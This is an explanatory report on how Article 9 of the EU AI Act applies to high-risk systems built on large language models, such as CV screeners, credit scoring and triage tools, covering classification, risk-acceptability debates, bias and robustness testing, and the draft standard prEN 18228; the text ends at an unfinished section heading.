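# Article 9 of the EU AI Act: Risk Management, Bias Detection and Robustness Testing for Systems Built on Large Language Models

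## What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems and where language models come in

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. A company's obligations depend mostly on what a system is used for, and much less on its technology. The Act bans a few practices, places strict requirements on "high-risk" uses, requires some transparency from systems such as chatbots, and imposes no requirements on other systems. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives social scoring as an example of a banned practice, and CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses.

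Article 9 is one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It obliges the company behind such a system to find the system's risks, reduce them, test the result and keep doing so for as long as the system is in use. The Commission drafted the first version of these requirements in 2021. The European Parliament Research briefing *AI Act* (2025) recounts that the Council and the Parliament later added a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which include large language models such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini. A company that builds a CV screener on someone else's language model therefore has to read the high-risk requirements and the general-purpose chapter together.

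The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amending law (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. The legislators cited late technical standards and the slow set-up of national authorities. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

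### How a use becomes high-risk

Article 6 can classify an AI system as high-risk by two routes. The product route covers a system that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. The Annex III route covers any system whose intended purpose is on a closed list of uses in eight areas. The list includes recruitment, assessing the creditworthiness of individuals and triaging emergency patients.

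The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026, are the closest thing to an official interpretation of Article 6. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission has said it will adopt a final version by the end of 2026. No final version had appeared by mid-October. Secure Privacy expects market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, to start from the Commission's interpretation even though it isn't binding, so a company that classifies its system differently needs to document its reasons.

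The European Commission treats recruitment software as high-risk if its task involves evaluation. This includes software that scores a candidate's fit, ranks applicants or draws up a shortlist, even if a recruiter reviews every result. Software that converts CVs into another file format or sorts degrees into standard categories can stay out of the high-risk class. A tool that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications set by a recruiter is also outside the class, but one that works out the necessary qualifications itself is high-risk. This last distinction is particularly awkward for language models, because the two tools may differ by only one sentence in their instructions.

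Credit scoring is high-risk when the system assesses an individual for an essential service: a loan, a mortgage, a bank account, housing, or a telephone contract. Systems that only assess companies are excluded, as are those whose main purpose is to detect fraud. The Commission also excludes holiday loans and premium credit cards, but the provider has to show that its system serves only such non-essential products. A chatbot that helps customers fill in the application form is also excluded, even if it tells them how an answer may affect their chances, as long as it takes no part in the assessment.

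Emergency triage software can be high-risk by either route. If it qualifies as a medical device and medical device law requires an outside assessment, it is high-risk as a product and the August 2028 date applies. If it is not a medical device, it falls under Annex III and the December 2027 date applies. The European Commission's example of a high-risk system under Annex III is a mental health crisis chatbot that judges the urgency of incoming messages without making a clinical assessment. A tool that transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords is not high-risk, because it does not classify the call. Software that listens to the call for signs of a life-threatening emergency and helps the call-taker grade its severity is high-risk.

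Article 6(3) contains an exception. A provider can take an Annex III system out of the high-risk class if the system does no more than one of these things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate documents;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment;
- prepare an assessment that somebody else will make.

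The Commission wants providers to read these conditions narrowly. A system does not meet them just because the provider adds a human reviewer or argues in general terms that the system is harmless. A system that profiles people can never use the exception. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, economic situation or health. A language model that rates job applicants or borrowers does this, so the exception is in practice unavailable for CV scoring and consumer credit scoring.

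Summarisers are harder to classify. A model that condenses a ten-page application into five lines determines what the recruiter sees. In examples from other areas, the European Commission denies the exception to tools that label material "useful" or "less useful", or that hide documents. By that reasoning, many summarisers would not qualify, but a provider could argue that one that only restates facts does. Splitting the product into components does not help it qualify. If one component extracts data, another compares it with the job advert and a third writes a recommendation, the Commission treats the whole chain as a single system. It applies the same approach to AI agents that work together.

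A provider that relies on the exception must write down its reasons before release and register the system in an EU database. An authority can later ask for that document, and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules.

### Who carries the duty

The Act places most duties on the **provider**, the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The **deployer**, the organisation that uses the system in its professional activity, has lighter duties, such as following the instructions for use, assigning people to oversee the system and monitoring its performance. The Act has no single term for the company that makes the underlying language model, so this report calls it the **model supplier**.

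Suppose a software firm buys access to a language model, builds a CV screener on it and sells the screener to a supermarket chain. The software firm is the provider, the supermarket is the deployer, and the company that trained the model is the model supplier. Article 9 binds the software firm. If the supermarket builds the screener itself for its own hiring, it is both provider and deployer.

A company can also become a provider without meaning to. Under Article 25(1), this happens when it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. The third case applies to general-purpose chatbots. An employer that gives a chatbot its own scoring instructions and runs every job application through it has changed the chatbot's purpose and takes on the full set of provider duties.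 It is much less clear whether a single recruiter who pastes in two CVs and asks which is better has done the same. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle how much a user must do to change a system's purpose.

The chatbot may, however, have been high-risk from the start. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies in instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if those materials present a system as good for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as intended. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing shows the product doing it, for example sorting job applications. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as in effect a presumption against broadly marketed systems and thinks it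 may set a high bar, since many vendors advertise for human resources and legal work. If the final guidelines keep this passage, some chatbot vendors will have to either remove such examples from all their materials or comply with Article 9 themselves.

The Omnibus gives original providers a further reason to exclude high-risk uses. Under the new Article 25(2), the original provider of a repurposed system must give the new provider adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores such a clause has a provider's duties but no claim to help under Article 25(2).

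Article 25(4) is more useful to a company that deliberately builds on a bought model. It requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs in order to comply. It has no opt-out for suppliers that exclude high-risk use. It exempts free and open-source components, except general-purpose AI models.

The model supplier also has duties under the chapter on general-purpose models, which has applied since 2 August 2025. It must document the model, give information to the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Suppliers of the most capable models must also evaluate them for systemic risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply to the model whatever it is later used for, so a supplier can meet them all even if a CV screener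 built on its model marks down applicants for their names. The screener's provider is responsible for testing for that bias.

The Commission supervises the models, and national authorities supervise most high-risk systems. However, when the same company or group makes both the model and the system, the Commission's AI Office now has exclusive competence over the system too. Exceptions include certain systems from financial institutions, which stay with their usual supervisors.

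### Requirements, conformity assessment and fines

A high-risk system has to meet seven articles of requirements:

- **Article 9**: a risk management process that runs through the system's whole life.
- **Article 10**: suitable data for training, validation and testing, including checks for bias.
- **Article 11**: technical documentation that shows how the system complies.
- **Article 12**: automatic logs of what the system does.
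- **Article 13**: instructions that let the deployer understand and use the output properly.
- **Article 14**: a design that lets people oversee the system, and override or stop it.
- **Article 15**: appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Article 10 is hard to apply to systems built on a bought model. If developers don't use techniques that involve training a model, its data rules cover only the test data. A firm that only writes instructions for another company's model could argue that this narrower rule applies to it, but its system still relies on a trained model, and the wording allows both readings.

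Before release, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets these requirements. For remote biometric identification and the other biometric uses in Annex III, the assessment can involve a notified body, an independent organisation officially authorised to assess products. For all other Annex III uses, including recruitment and credit, the provider carries out the assessment alone. It verifies that its quality management system complies, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and, for most uses, registers the system. Triage software that counts as a medical device follows the medical device procedure instead.

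Nobody outside the provider needs to read the documentation for a CV-screening system before it starts screening applicants. An authority may ask for the documentation later, perhaps after a complaint, but it will then have to rely mostly on the provider's own tests and records.

Article 99 sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the provider's obligations. The maximum is €7.5 million or 1% for giving an authority incorrect or misleading information, and €35 million or 7% for banned practices. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and the European Union has extended this rule to "small mid-caps", the next size up. It has also introduced penalties for withholding the cooperation that Article 25 requires, which gives a provider some leverage over a reluctant model supplier.

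### How a language model produces its output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it calculates a score for every token that could come next and turns the scores into probabilities. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

The text at the start is the **prompt**. In a commercial product, it is usually much longer than what the user types. A CV screener's prompt might contain the provider's standing instructions, the job advert, a scoring scale, the CV and extracts from a company database. The probabilities depend on all of it, including wording and layout that a human reader would consider irrelevant.

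Picking the next token is called **sampling**, because the software normally draws at random according to the probabilities. **Temperature** is a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

For example, a simple screener might answer only "invite" or "reject" and, for a certain CV, score "invite" at 2 and "reject" at 1. The probability of an invitation would then be 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. At a temperature of 1, two runs with the same CV and settings would give different answers about 39% of the time.

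Setting the temperature to zero makes the software choose the top-scoring token every time. This removes the deliberate randomness but does not guarantee identical answers. On a supplier's shared servers, tiny rounding differences between runs can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher, and one different token early on can change the rest of the answer. Some suppliers do not let customers set the temperature on models that write out their reasoning before answering.

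The scores come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. A **model version** is one particular set of weights. Suppliers often sell access under a general name that points to the current version, sometimes alongside dated versions that stay fixed until the supplier retires them. If a provider uses the general name, its screener can score the same CV differently after the supplier switches versions, even with the same prompt and temperature.

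## The text of Article 9, paragraph by paragraph

The Digital Omnibus postponed Article 9 but did not change its wording. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 9* shows no amendments. The first five of the article's ten paragraphs describe a process for managing risk, and the next three deal with testing. The last two cover vulnerable groups and companies that already run a similar process under other EU laws.

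### Paragraphs 1 and 2: the process

Paragraph 1 requires a risk management system that is "established, implemented, documented and maintained". The Act defines none of these words. On a sensible reading, the provider's management must approve written procedures, staff must follow them, and someone must keep them up to date and be able to show them to an authority. Test results alone are not enough if nobody had to act on them.

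Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Paragraph 5 also uses "hazard", which in product safety means a potential source of harm. A language model that scores the same CV differently when the name changes is a hazard. The harm is that an applicant misses out on an interview, and the size of the risk depends on how often this happens and how much it matters to the people affected.

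Paragraph 2 describes a "continuous iterative process" with four steps:

- **(a)** identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights in intended use;
- **(b)** estimate and evaluate the risks in intended use and also under "reasonably foreseeable misuse";
- **(c)** evaluate other risks that emerge from post-market monitoring, the provider's review of experience after release;
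- **(d)** adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures against the risks identified under point (a).

In step (a), "known" almost certainly covers more than what the provider has noticed, because otherwise a firm could shrink its duties by not looking. A provider building a CV screener can find published research on name bias in language models, so that risk is known. It is harder to say when a firm may stop searching for risks that nobody has documented. One rule of thumb is that the search should grow with the possible harm. An economic reading would let the firm stop once another round of searching costs more than the harm it can be expected to prevent. For a triage tool that might miss a heart attack, the first rule would require a long search, while the second could let the provider stop early if further searching is expensive and unlikely to find anything.

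Step (b) adds misuse, which means use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. An employer might use a screener tested on English CVs to assess Polish ones. The employer might also reject everyone below a certain score without opening their CVs, although the instructions call for human review.

Point (d) refers back only to point (a), which covers only intended use. Read literally, the text requires the provider to estimate the risk from those automatic rejections but not to do anything about it. In *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, a student paper in a Stanford–Vienna law series, Deman (2026) calls this a loophole. Following a legal commentary on the Act, she adds that it may be an editorial oversight.

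Other passages support a wider reading. Paragraph 5(a) requires the reduction of risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", without limiting these to the risks in point (a). Under Recital 65, mitigation measures should address both intended use and foreseeable misuse. A recital cannot override an article, and a provider could argue that paragraph 5 only describes measures that point (d) has already limited to intended use. But the duty to evaluate misuse would then serve almost no purpose, so the wider reading seems better.

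The gap is also smaller than it looks because the process repeats. If monitoring reveals a bias in normal use, that bias becomes a known risk, and point (a) covers it in the next round. Only misuse stays outside point (a). A provider that ignores misuse for this reason takes a legal risk to save little, since the recital does not require extra training of the AI system to address it. For example, the screener's software could refuse CVs in untested languages, or hide the score until the recruiter has opened the CV. The instructions for use should also describe known circumstances of misuse.

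### Paragraphs 3 and 4: which risks count

Paragraph 3 limits the whole article to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the development or design of the system, or by providing "adequate technical information". The limit comes from the Council's draft. Deman notes that providers don't even have to identify and analyse risks outside this limit, which she finds hard to reconcile with the preventive purpose of Article 9.

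In practice, a firm also cannot know whether it can reduce a risk until it has identified that risk. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act into questions for developers of hiring tools, and one of them is about foreseeable risks that cannot reasonably be mitigated. If a developer answers it in writing, an authority can at least check the answer.

For a system built on a bought model, the important question is whether paragraph 3 excludes bias that came with the model. A provider could argue that it does, because the bias arose in training data the provider never saw, it sits in weights the provider cannot change, and the model supplier may not explain it.

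The argument is weak, because paragraph 3 refers to the design of the high-risk system, and the model is only one part of that. The firm could choose another model. It can remove names and photographs before the model reads a CV, or have the model extract qualifications and let ordinary software compare them with the job requirements. It can also warn employers about differences that remain. Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, also read Article 9 as covering risks from biased outputs, and they make no exception for bias from someone else's training data.

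Some bias will remain after these measures. Even if the firm removes the name, a school, an address or a gap for parental leave can still reveal the same information, which Deman discusses as the problem of proxies. If paragraph 3 released the provider from responsibility for bias it could not remove, the bias that is hardest to remove would receive the least attention. It makes more sense to treat the remaining bias as residual risk, which the provider must then judge under paragraph 5. The exclusion would still cover problems that no feature of the screener can influence, such as an employer that never invites the applicants the screener recommends. No court has ruled on this point, and none is likely to before the requirements apply.

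Paragraph 4 requires the provider to consider how measures under the different requirements affect one another. Measuring ethnic bias may require data about ethnic origin, which creates a privacy risk. Detailed logs help trace a wrong decision but also store thousands of CVs. The provider has to find an "appropriate balance", but the paragraph does not rank the interests involved.

### Paragraph 5: the order of measures and the residual risk

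Paragraph 5 requires measures that leave both the residual risk from each hazard and the system's overall residual risk at a level the provider can judge acceptable. The overall requirement matters because small hazards add up. If three independent faults each change 2% of a screener's decisions, together they affect about 5.9% of applicants (1 − 0.98³). A provider that assesses each fault only separately may miss this combined effect.

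The provider first eliminates or reduces risks through design and development, "in as far as technically feasible". Where it cannot eliminate a risk, it adds controls as appropriate. It also gives deployers the information required by Article 13 and, where appropriate, training, but this does not replace the first two steps. For name bias, removing the name is a design measure, sending borderline cases to a second recruiter is a control, and a sentence in the manual about measured differences between groups is information.

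The provider must also consider what the deployer is likely to know and the setting in which people will use the system. A warning about confidence scores may be enough for a trained recruitment team but not for a supermarket manager who hires twice a year.

Instead of "technically feasible", the Commission's 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", a phrase from medical device law. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes how the phrase was applied to medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected that the standard for device risk management let manufacturers weigh costs, and a later clarification ruled out economic considerations. The industry group for the bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about when manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to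 keep cost calculations in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino concluded that the strict rule encouraged concealment, and they supported the European Parliament's amendments, which relied on reasonableness instead.

The final text contains only some of those amendments. The legislators kept "technically feasible", "reasonably foreseeable" and "appropriate and targeted". They left out the Parliament's requirement that risks be "reasonably judged" acceptable and its provision for weighing measures against the system's benefits. The involvement of experts and external stakeholders appears only in Recital 65, with the qualifier "when relevant".

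Deman reads the new wording as less strict than the old. Taken literally, though, it still makes no allowance for cost. For example, running every CV through three different models and comparing the answers is technically feasible but costs roughly three times as much. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought the phrase would be workable only in combination with the other references to reasonableness. Paragraphs 2(d) and 3 still contain enough of these references for a provider to defend some weighing of costs.

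### Who decides what is acceptable

Paragraph 5 requires that residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who decides. In practice the provider decides first, because it assesses its own conformity for most Annex III uses. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) attributes this to the Act's criteria, which are often too abstract to apply without further assessment by the provider or deployer.

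A firm can often use accident figures and established practice to judge a physical hazard, but it has much less to draw on when judging a risk to a fundamental right such as non-discrimination. In product safety, an acceptable risk is one that society accepts in a given context, so a provider cannot decide what is acceptable by its own appetite for risk. But nobody has worked out what risks society accepts from a CV screener. Ethicists do not agree on how fair a system must be, or on how much privacy to give up for a gain in fairness.

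Fraser and Bello y Villarino see this mainly as a problem of legitimacy. Weighing rights against each other is difficult even for judges, who have a constitutional mandate to do it. Engineers have no such mandate, and their employers save money if they choose less mitigation when in doubt. Handing the question to standards bodies doesn't solve the problem, since industry insiders dominate them and few members have experience with human rights. Relying on the "state of the art" doesn't solve it either, because in practice that may mean whatever large technology companies do. They give the example of Google, which announced in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted to keep up with OpenAI.

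They would still weigh costs against benefits, but favour caution. Under the British principle "as low as reasonably practicable", a company may omit a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. They also want regulators to give detailed guidance and affected groups to have a say in what counts as acceptable.

The law-and-economics answer is more permissive. The provider adds measures as long as each one costs less than the harm it prevents, then weighs the remaining risk against the system's usefulness to society. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* also draws on cost-benefit analysis and proposes matching controls to the severity and uncertainty of the risk.

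Suppose a screener handles 100,000 applications a year. Removing names costs €30,000 and prevents 1,500 decisions that would have depended on the name, which comes to €20 per decision. That is worth paying on almost any view of the harm. A second recruiter for borderline cases costs €600,000 and prevents another 200, or €3,000 per decision. Whether that is worth paying depends on the monetary value placed on an interview lost because of a foreign-sounding name, and the method gives no way to set that value.

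Supporters of the economic reading accept that providers cannot express every right as a number. They propose combining several metrics with written reasons for each trade-off, partly because a firm that relies on one metric can pick the most flattering one. They also worry that after a scandal, a court may decide in hindsight that the risk was obvious, so they would borrow from company law and have courts examine whether the provider decided in good faith and on sufficient information, instead of judging the outcome. The analogy is imperfect because the company-law rule protects managers who take risks with the company's business, whereas Article 9 protects job applicants and patients who never agreed to the risk.

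Another objection is that Article 9 never mentions benefits, whereas medical device law expressly weighs them against risks. The legislators also dropped the amendment that would have added benefits to Article 9. A provider can still count lost usefulness against a safety measure, but it is much less clear that a useful system is permitted to produce more discrimination than a useless one.

Discrimination law sets a further limit. As Deman points out, the Act regulates bias as a technical property and leaves existing EU discrimination law unchanged. A court hearing a rejected applicant's claim against an employer will apply that law, whatever residual risk the provider has accepted. Cost-benefit analysis can therefore help a provider decide which precaution to take first and how much testing to do, but it is a poor basis for accepting a known difference in treatment by ethnic origin. The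 case for outside guidance is stronger for that decision, and providers will look first to the draft European standard, which has its own criteria for acceptability.

### Paragraphs 6 to 8: testing

Under paragraph 6, testing must help the provider choose the right risk management measures and ensure that the system performs "consistently" for its intended purpose and complies with the other requirements for high-risk systems. Consistency is a demanding requirement for a language model, which can give different answers about the same CV on two runs. Running each test case once is therefore not enough to show that the system regularly gives the right answer.

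A provider that wants to know what name removal achieves has to test the screener with and without it. Testing only the finished product would show how much bias is left but not which measure had reduced it, so it would do little to serve the first of these purposes.

Paragraph 7 allows tests in real-world conditions under Article 60, which has its own safeguards. Most bias tests don't need real-world conditions, because the provider can use invented or stored CVs and no applicant's chances depend on the result. But these tests cannot show how recruiters react to the scores. If recruiters read only the top ten CVs, a small difference in scores may make a large difference to whose CVs are read.

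Paragraph 8 requires testing during development, as appropriate, and in every case before release. The provider must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A metric is the quantity measured, such as the flip rate, which is the share of cases in which the decision changes when it should not. A probabilistic threshold is a limit on how often the system may fail. For example, a firm might decide in advance that no more than 1% of decisions may change when only the name on a CV changes. The firm can use statistics to work out how many CVs it needs to test to show this.

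The Act sets no numerical thresholds for this testing and, as Deman notes, gives no guidance on choosing them. Providers therefore have considerable freedom, especially in testing for bias, where the possible metrics conflict. A screening system may invite men and women at the same rate and still miss a larger share of qualified women than of qualified men. Paragraph 8 requires providers to choose their metric before the test, so they cannot wait to see which one the system passes, but they can still choose a lenient one.

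Paragraph 5 offers some protection against that. The threshold should follow from the judgement about acceptable risk, and under Recital 65, providers should explain their choice of measures. If a firm writes "1%" into its test plan without explaining why it is tolerable for one applicant in a hundred to be affected, passing the test proves little about compliance.

Paragraph 8 does not mention tests after release, but the lifecycle process in paragraph 2 will often make them necessary. For example, if the model supplier changes the model, old test results may no longer describe the system in use.

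### Paragraphs 9 and 10: vulnerable groups and existing procedures

Paragraph 9 requires providers to consider whether the system is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 and, "as appropriate, other vulnerable groups". Deman gives ethnic minorities as an example of such a group. An overall accuracy figure can hide this harm. A triage tool might classify 95% of all messages correctly and still do badly on messages from parents about infants, if these make up a small part of the test set. The provider needs separate results for each group, and enough cases in each to make them meaningful.

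The paragraph refers to the risk management system in "paragraphs 1 to 7", which leaves out the metrics and thresholds in paragraph 8. This is probably a leftover from renumbering, since the metrics were in paragraph 7 of the Commission's proposal, and it would be odd to consider children in every part of the system except the metrics and thresholds.

Under paragraph 10, a provider that already has to manage risks under other EU law can combine those procedures with the ones Article 9 requires. The Commission's proposal had a similar rule only for credit institutions, but the final text covers all such providers. A bank, for example, can use its existing committees, model inventory and validation reports.

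A bank will usually have to add to its existing risk procedures, because these mostly cover losses to the bank. Wrongly refusing reliable borrowers from a small minority may cost the bank very little, but it is a risk to a fundamental right. A maker of medical software has a similar problem, because device law allows it to weigh benefits against risks and Article 9 does not mention doing so. Its combined file has to satisfy both laws.

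### How Articles 10 and 15 bring in bias and robustness

Article 9 does not use the word "bias", but it covers bias as a risk to fundamental rights. Paragraph 6 also covers it by requiring tests to ensure compliance with the other requirements, including Articles 10 and 15.

Article 10(2)(f), as given in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires providers to examine their data sets for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Point (g) requires appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The Act does not define bias, and Deman observes that the word means different things in statistics and psychology, which call for different remedies. She also notes that Article 10 covers biases that are "likely" to do harm, while Article 9 covers risks that are reasonably foreseeable. A rare but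 predictable failure could therefore fall under Article 9 alone.

A firm that only writes prompts for a bought model may owe more than good testing data, depending on how one reads the words "techniques involving the training of AI models" in paragraph 6. Deman gives rule-based systems as the example of systems without such techniques, and a language model is not rule-based. On that view, the firm falls under paragraph 1 and its rules for training data, so it would have to answer for the quality of data that it has never seen and that the supplier may only have summarised.

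The narrower duty seems more workable, and the text gives it some support, because paragraph 6 refers to the development of the *system* and even paragraph 1 applies only "whenever such data sets are used". Once the firm fine-tunes the model by training it further on its own examples, the argument no longer works for those examples. Sample CVs in a prompt are a borderline case. They don't change the model's weights, but if they all come from men the employer hired in the past, they can influence the scores. Article 9 covers that effect whether or not the samples count as training data.

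Under either reading, the test set must be relevant, sufficiently representative and reflect the setting in which people will use the system. CVs from American office workers are a doubtful basis for testing a tool that selects shop staff in Portugal. According to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, testing data are used for an "independent evaluation" of the system, so developers who have adjusted the prompt until it worked on one set of CVs need other CVs for the final test.

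Comparing groups may require special-category data, such as ethnic origin or health. The Omnibus moved the permission for this from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data*, a provider may use such data only if it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and if other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice. Tests with invented applicants are therefore the natural starting point. A provider that does use special-category data must protect them, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

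Other parties must not receive or access the data. If a language model runs on its supplier's servers, a firm that puts applicants' ethnic origin into the prompt is sending it to another company. The firm can avoid this by keeping the group labels on its own computers and matching them with the model's answers afterwards.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and the Act gives no figure here either. Article 15 also requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to address feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This could happen if a screener learned from its own shortlists.

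Deman finds that no article addresses one source of bias, the interaction between several AI systems. Each provider is responsible only for its own system, so no one is responsible for the combination. This may overstate the gap, because the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other AI systems, and Recital 65 mentions risks from the environment in which a system operates. If many applicants write their CVs with the same chatbot, a provider can foresee that and test whether its screener favours the chatbot's style. A provider can do much less about an employer that runs three vendors' tools in a row.

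### What a test can contribute to each paragraph

Companies can use existing international standards for some of these tests. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches Article 9 with such standards, including ISO/IEC TR 24027 on bias and the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. Following these standards creates no legal presumption of compliance, but they provide recognised methods for producing the evidence below.

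| Paragraph of Article 9 | Evidence from a bias or robustness test |
|---|---|
| 1: a documented system | Dated test plans and results, with a record of who acted on them |
| 2: four repeated steps | Flip rates and group differences in intended use; the same tests under foreseeable misuse, such as untested languages; repeat tests when monitoring reveals a problem |
| 3: risks that can be reduced | Results with and without a design measure, showing whether the provider can reduce a bias inherited from the model |
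| 4: combined effect of measures | Side effects of a bias measure, such as a loss of accuracy |
| 5: acceptable residual risk | The bias or instability left after each measure, and the total; the reasons for accepting it have to come from elsewhere |
| 6: consistent performance and compliance | Repeated runs on the same input; results on representative test data that meet Article 10 |
| 7: real-world testing | How recruiters, lenders or nurses respond to the output |
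| 8: metrics and thresholds | Proof that the provider fixed both before the test, and the result against each threshold |
| 9: minors and vulnerable groups | Separate results for each relevant group, with the number of cases |
| 10: combination with other procedures | Harm to applicants or patients, added to existing validation reports |

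## The draft European standard on AI risk management

Article 9 requires providers to manage risk but leaves them to decide how to organise the work, how to test and how much risk may remain. Two European standards organisations are writing a standard, prEN 18228, that turns the article into a procedure. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft, and the adopted version will be EN 18228.

### What a harmonised standard does in law

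Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly set out essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards. The Commission requests a standard, a recognised organisation writes it, and the Commission checks whether it properly covers the law's requirements. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider who follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, which is known as the **presumption of conformity**.

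Following a harmonised standard is voluntary. The maker of a CV screener that does not follow one has to convince the authority that its own method satisfies Article 9. If the maker does follow the standard, the authority can still rebut the presumption of conformity by showing that the system breaches the Act, but it has to explain why following the standard was not enough.

The organisations for AI are the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, private bodies whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. They set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission confirmed that it had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act and that an uncited standard creates no presumption of conformity.

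Many companies already use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Commission had found it unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement, partly because it deals with risks to an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act deals with harm to people.

### The process in prEN 18228

CEN and CENELEC's draft standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026 and is 71 pages long. Its contents list, scope and most of its definitions are free to read, but the detailed clauses are only in the paid text, which costs at least €173.40 from the German standards body DIN.

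The draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life, and it applies to providers of any size. Its introduction describes the basis as "product-safety-focused risk management". The clauses follow almost the same order as ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. Unlike that standard, the draft has no separate clause on weighing benefits against risks, which is consistent with Article 9, where benefits are not mentioned.

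A provider needs **risk acceptability criteria** before it analyses any risk. Clause 4 makes management responsible for the policy for setting them, and it separates the criteria for each residual risk from those for the overall residual risk. For a CV screener, the policy might derive limits from discrimination law and from talks with groups that represent applicants. One criterion might then be that changing only the applicant's name may change no more than 1% of invitations.

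The draft requires these criteria to be objective but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". "Bias should be low" is not objective, because two reviewers could apply it to the same result and disagree. A numerical limit is objective, whether it is 1% or 5%. An annex covers objective evidence for the criteria, which should make an arbitrary number harder to defend. Two providers could still follow the process and set very different limits, so the standard will not settle the legal dispute over acceptable risk.

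This may cause problems when the Commission reviews the final text. Its checklist requires a standard to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Requirements should also concern a product's design and properties rather than a company's competence or resources. The draft lets the provider choose the level and has a clause on staff competence. The problem is partly due to Article 9 itself, which regulates a management process. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, identified 18 separate requirements in the article and classified them all as process requirements.

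With the criteria in place, the provider works through these steps:

1. **Plan and file.** The provider writes a risk management plan and keeps a risk management file, the set of records that the process produces.
2. **Risk analysis.** It starts from the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, which can be intentional or accidental. It then identifies the system's relevant characteristics and hazards, and estimates each risk.
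3. **Risk evaluation.** It compares each estimate with the acceptability criteria.
4. **Testing.** It writes a test plan with objectives, methods and a schedule, checks that the tests follow the plan, and reports the results.
5. **Risk control.** It chooses measures in a set order, verifies that they are in place, and evaluates the risk that remains.
6. **Overall residual risk and review.** It judges the remaining risks together and reviews the whole process.
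7. **After release.** It collects information about the system in use, reviews it and acts on it.

The test plan belongs in the risk management file. With a dated plan, the provider can show an authority that it fixed its metrics and thresholds before the test, as Article 9(8) requires.

Under the draft's definition, verification needs objective evidence that a requirement has been met. A firm that removes names from CVs therefore needs to check that the names don't reach the model another way, such as in an email address or a reference letter, and cannot simply point to the code that removes them.

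### From hazard to harm: a CV screener

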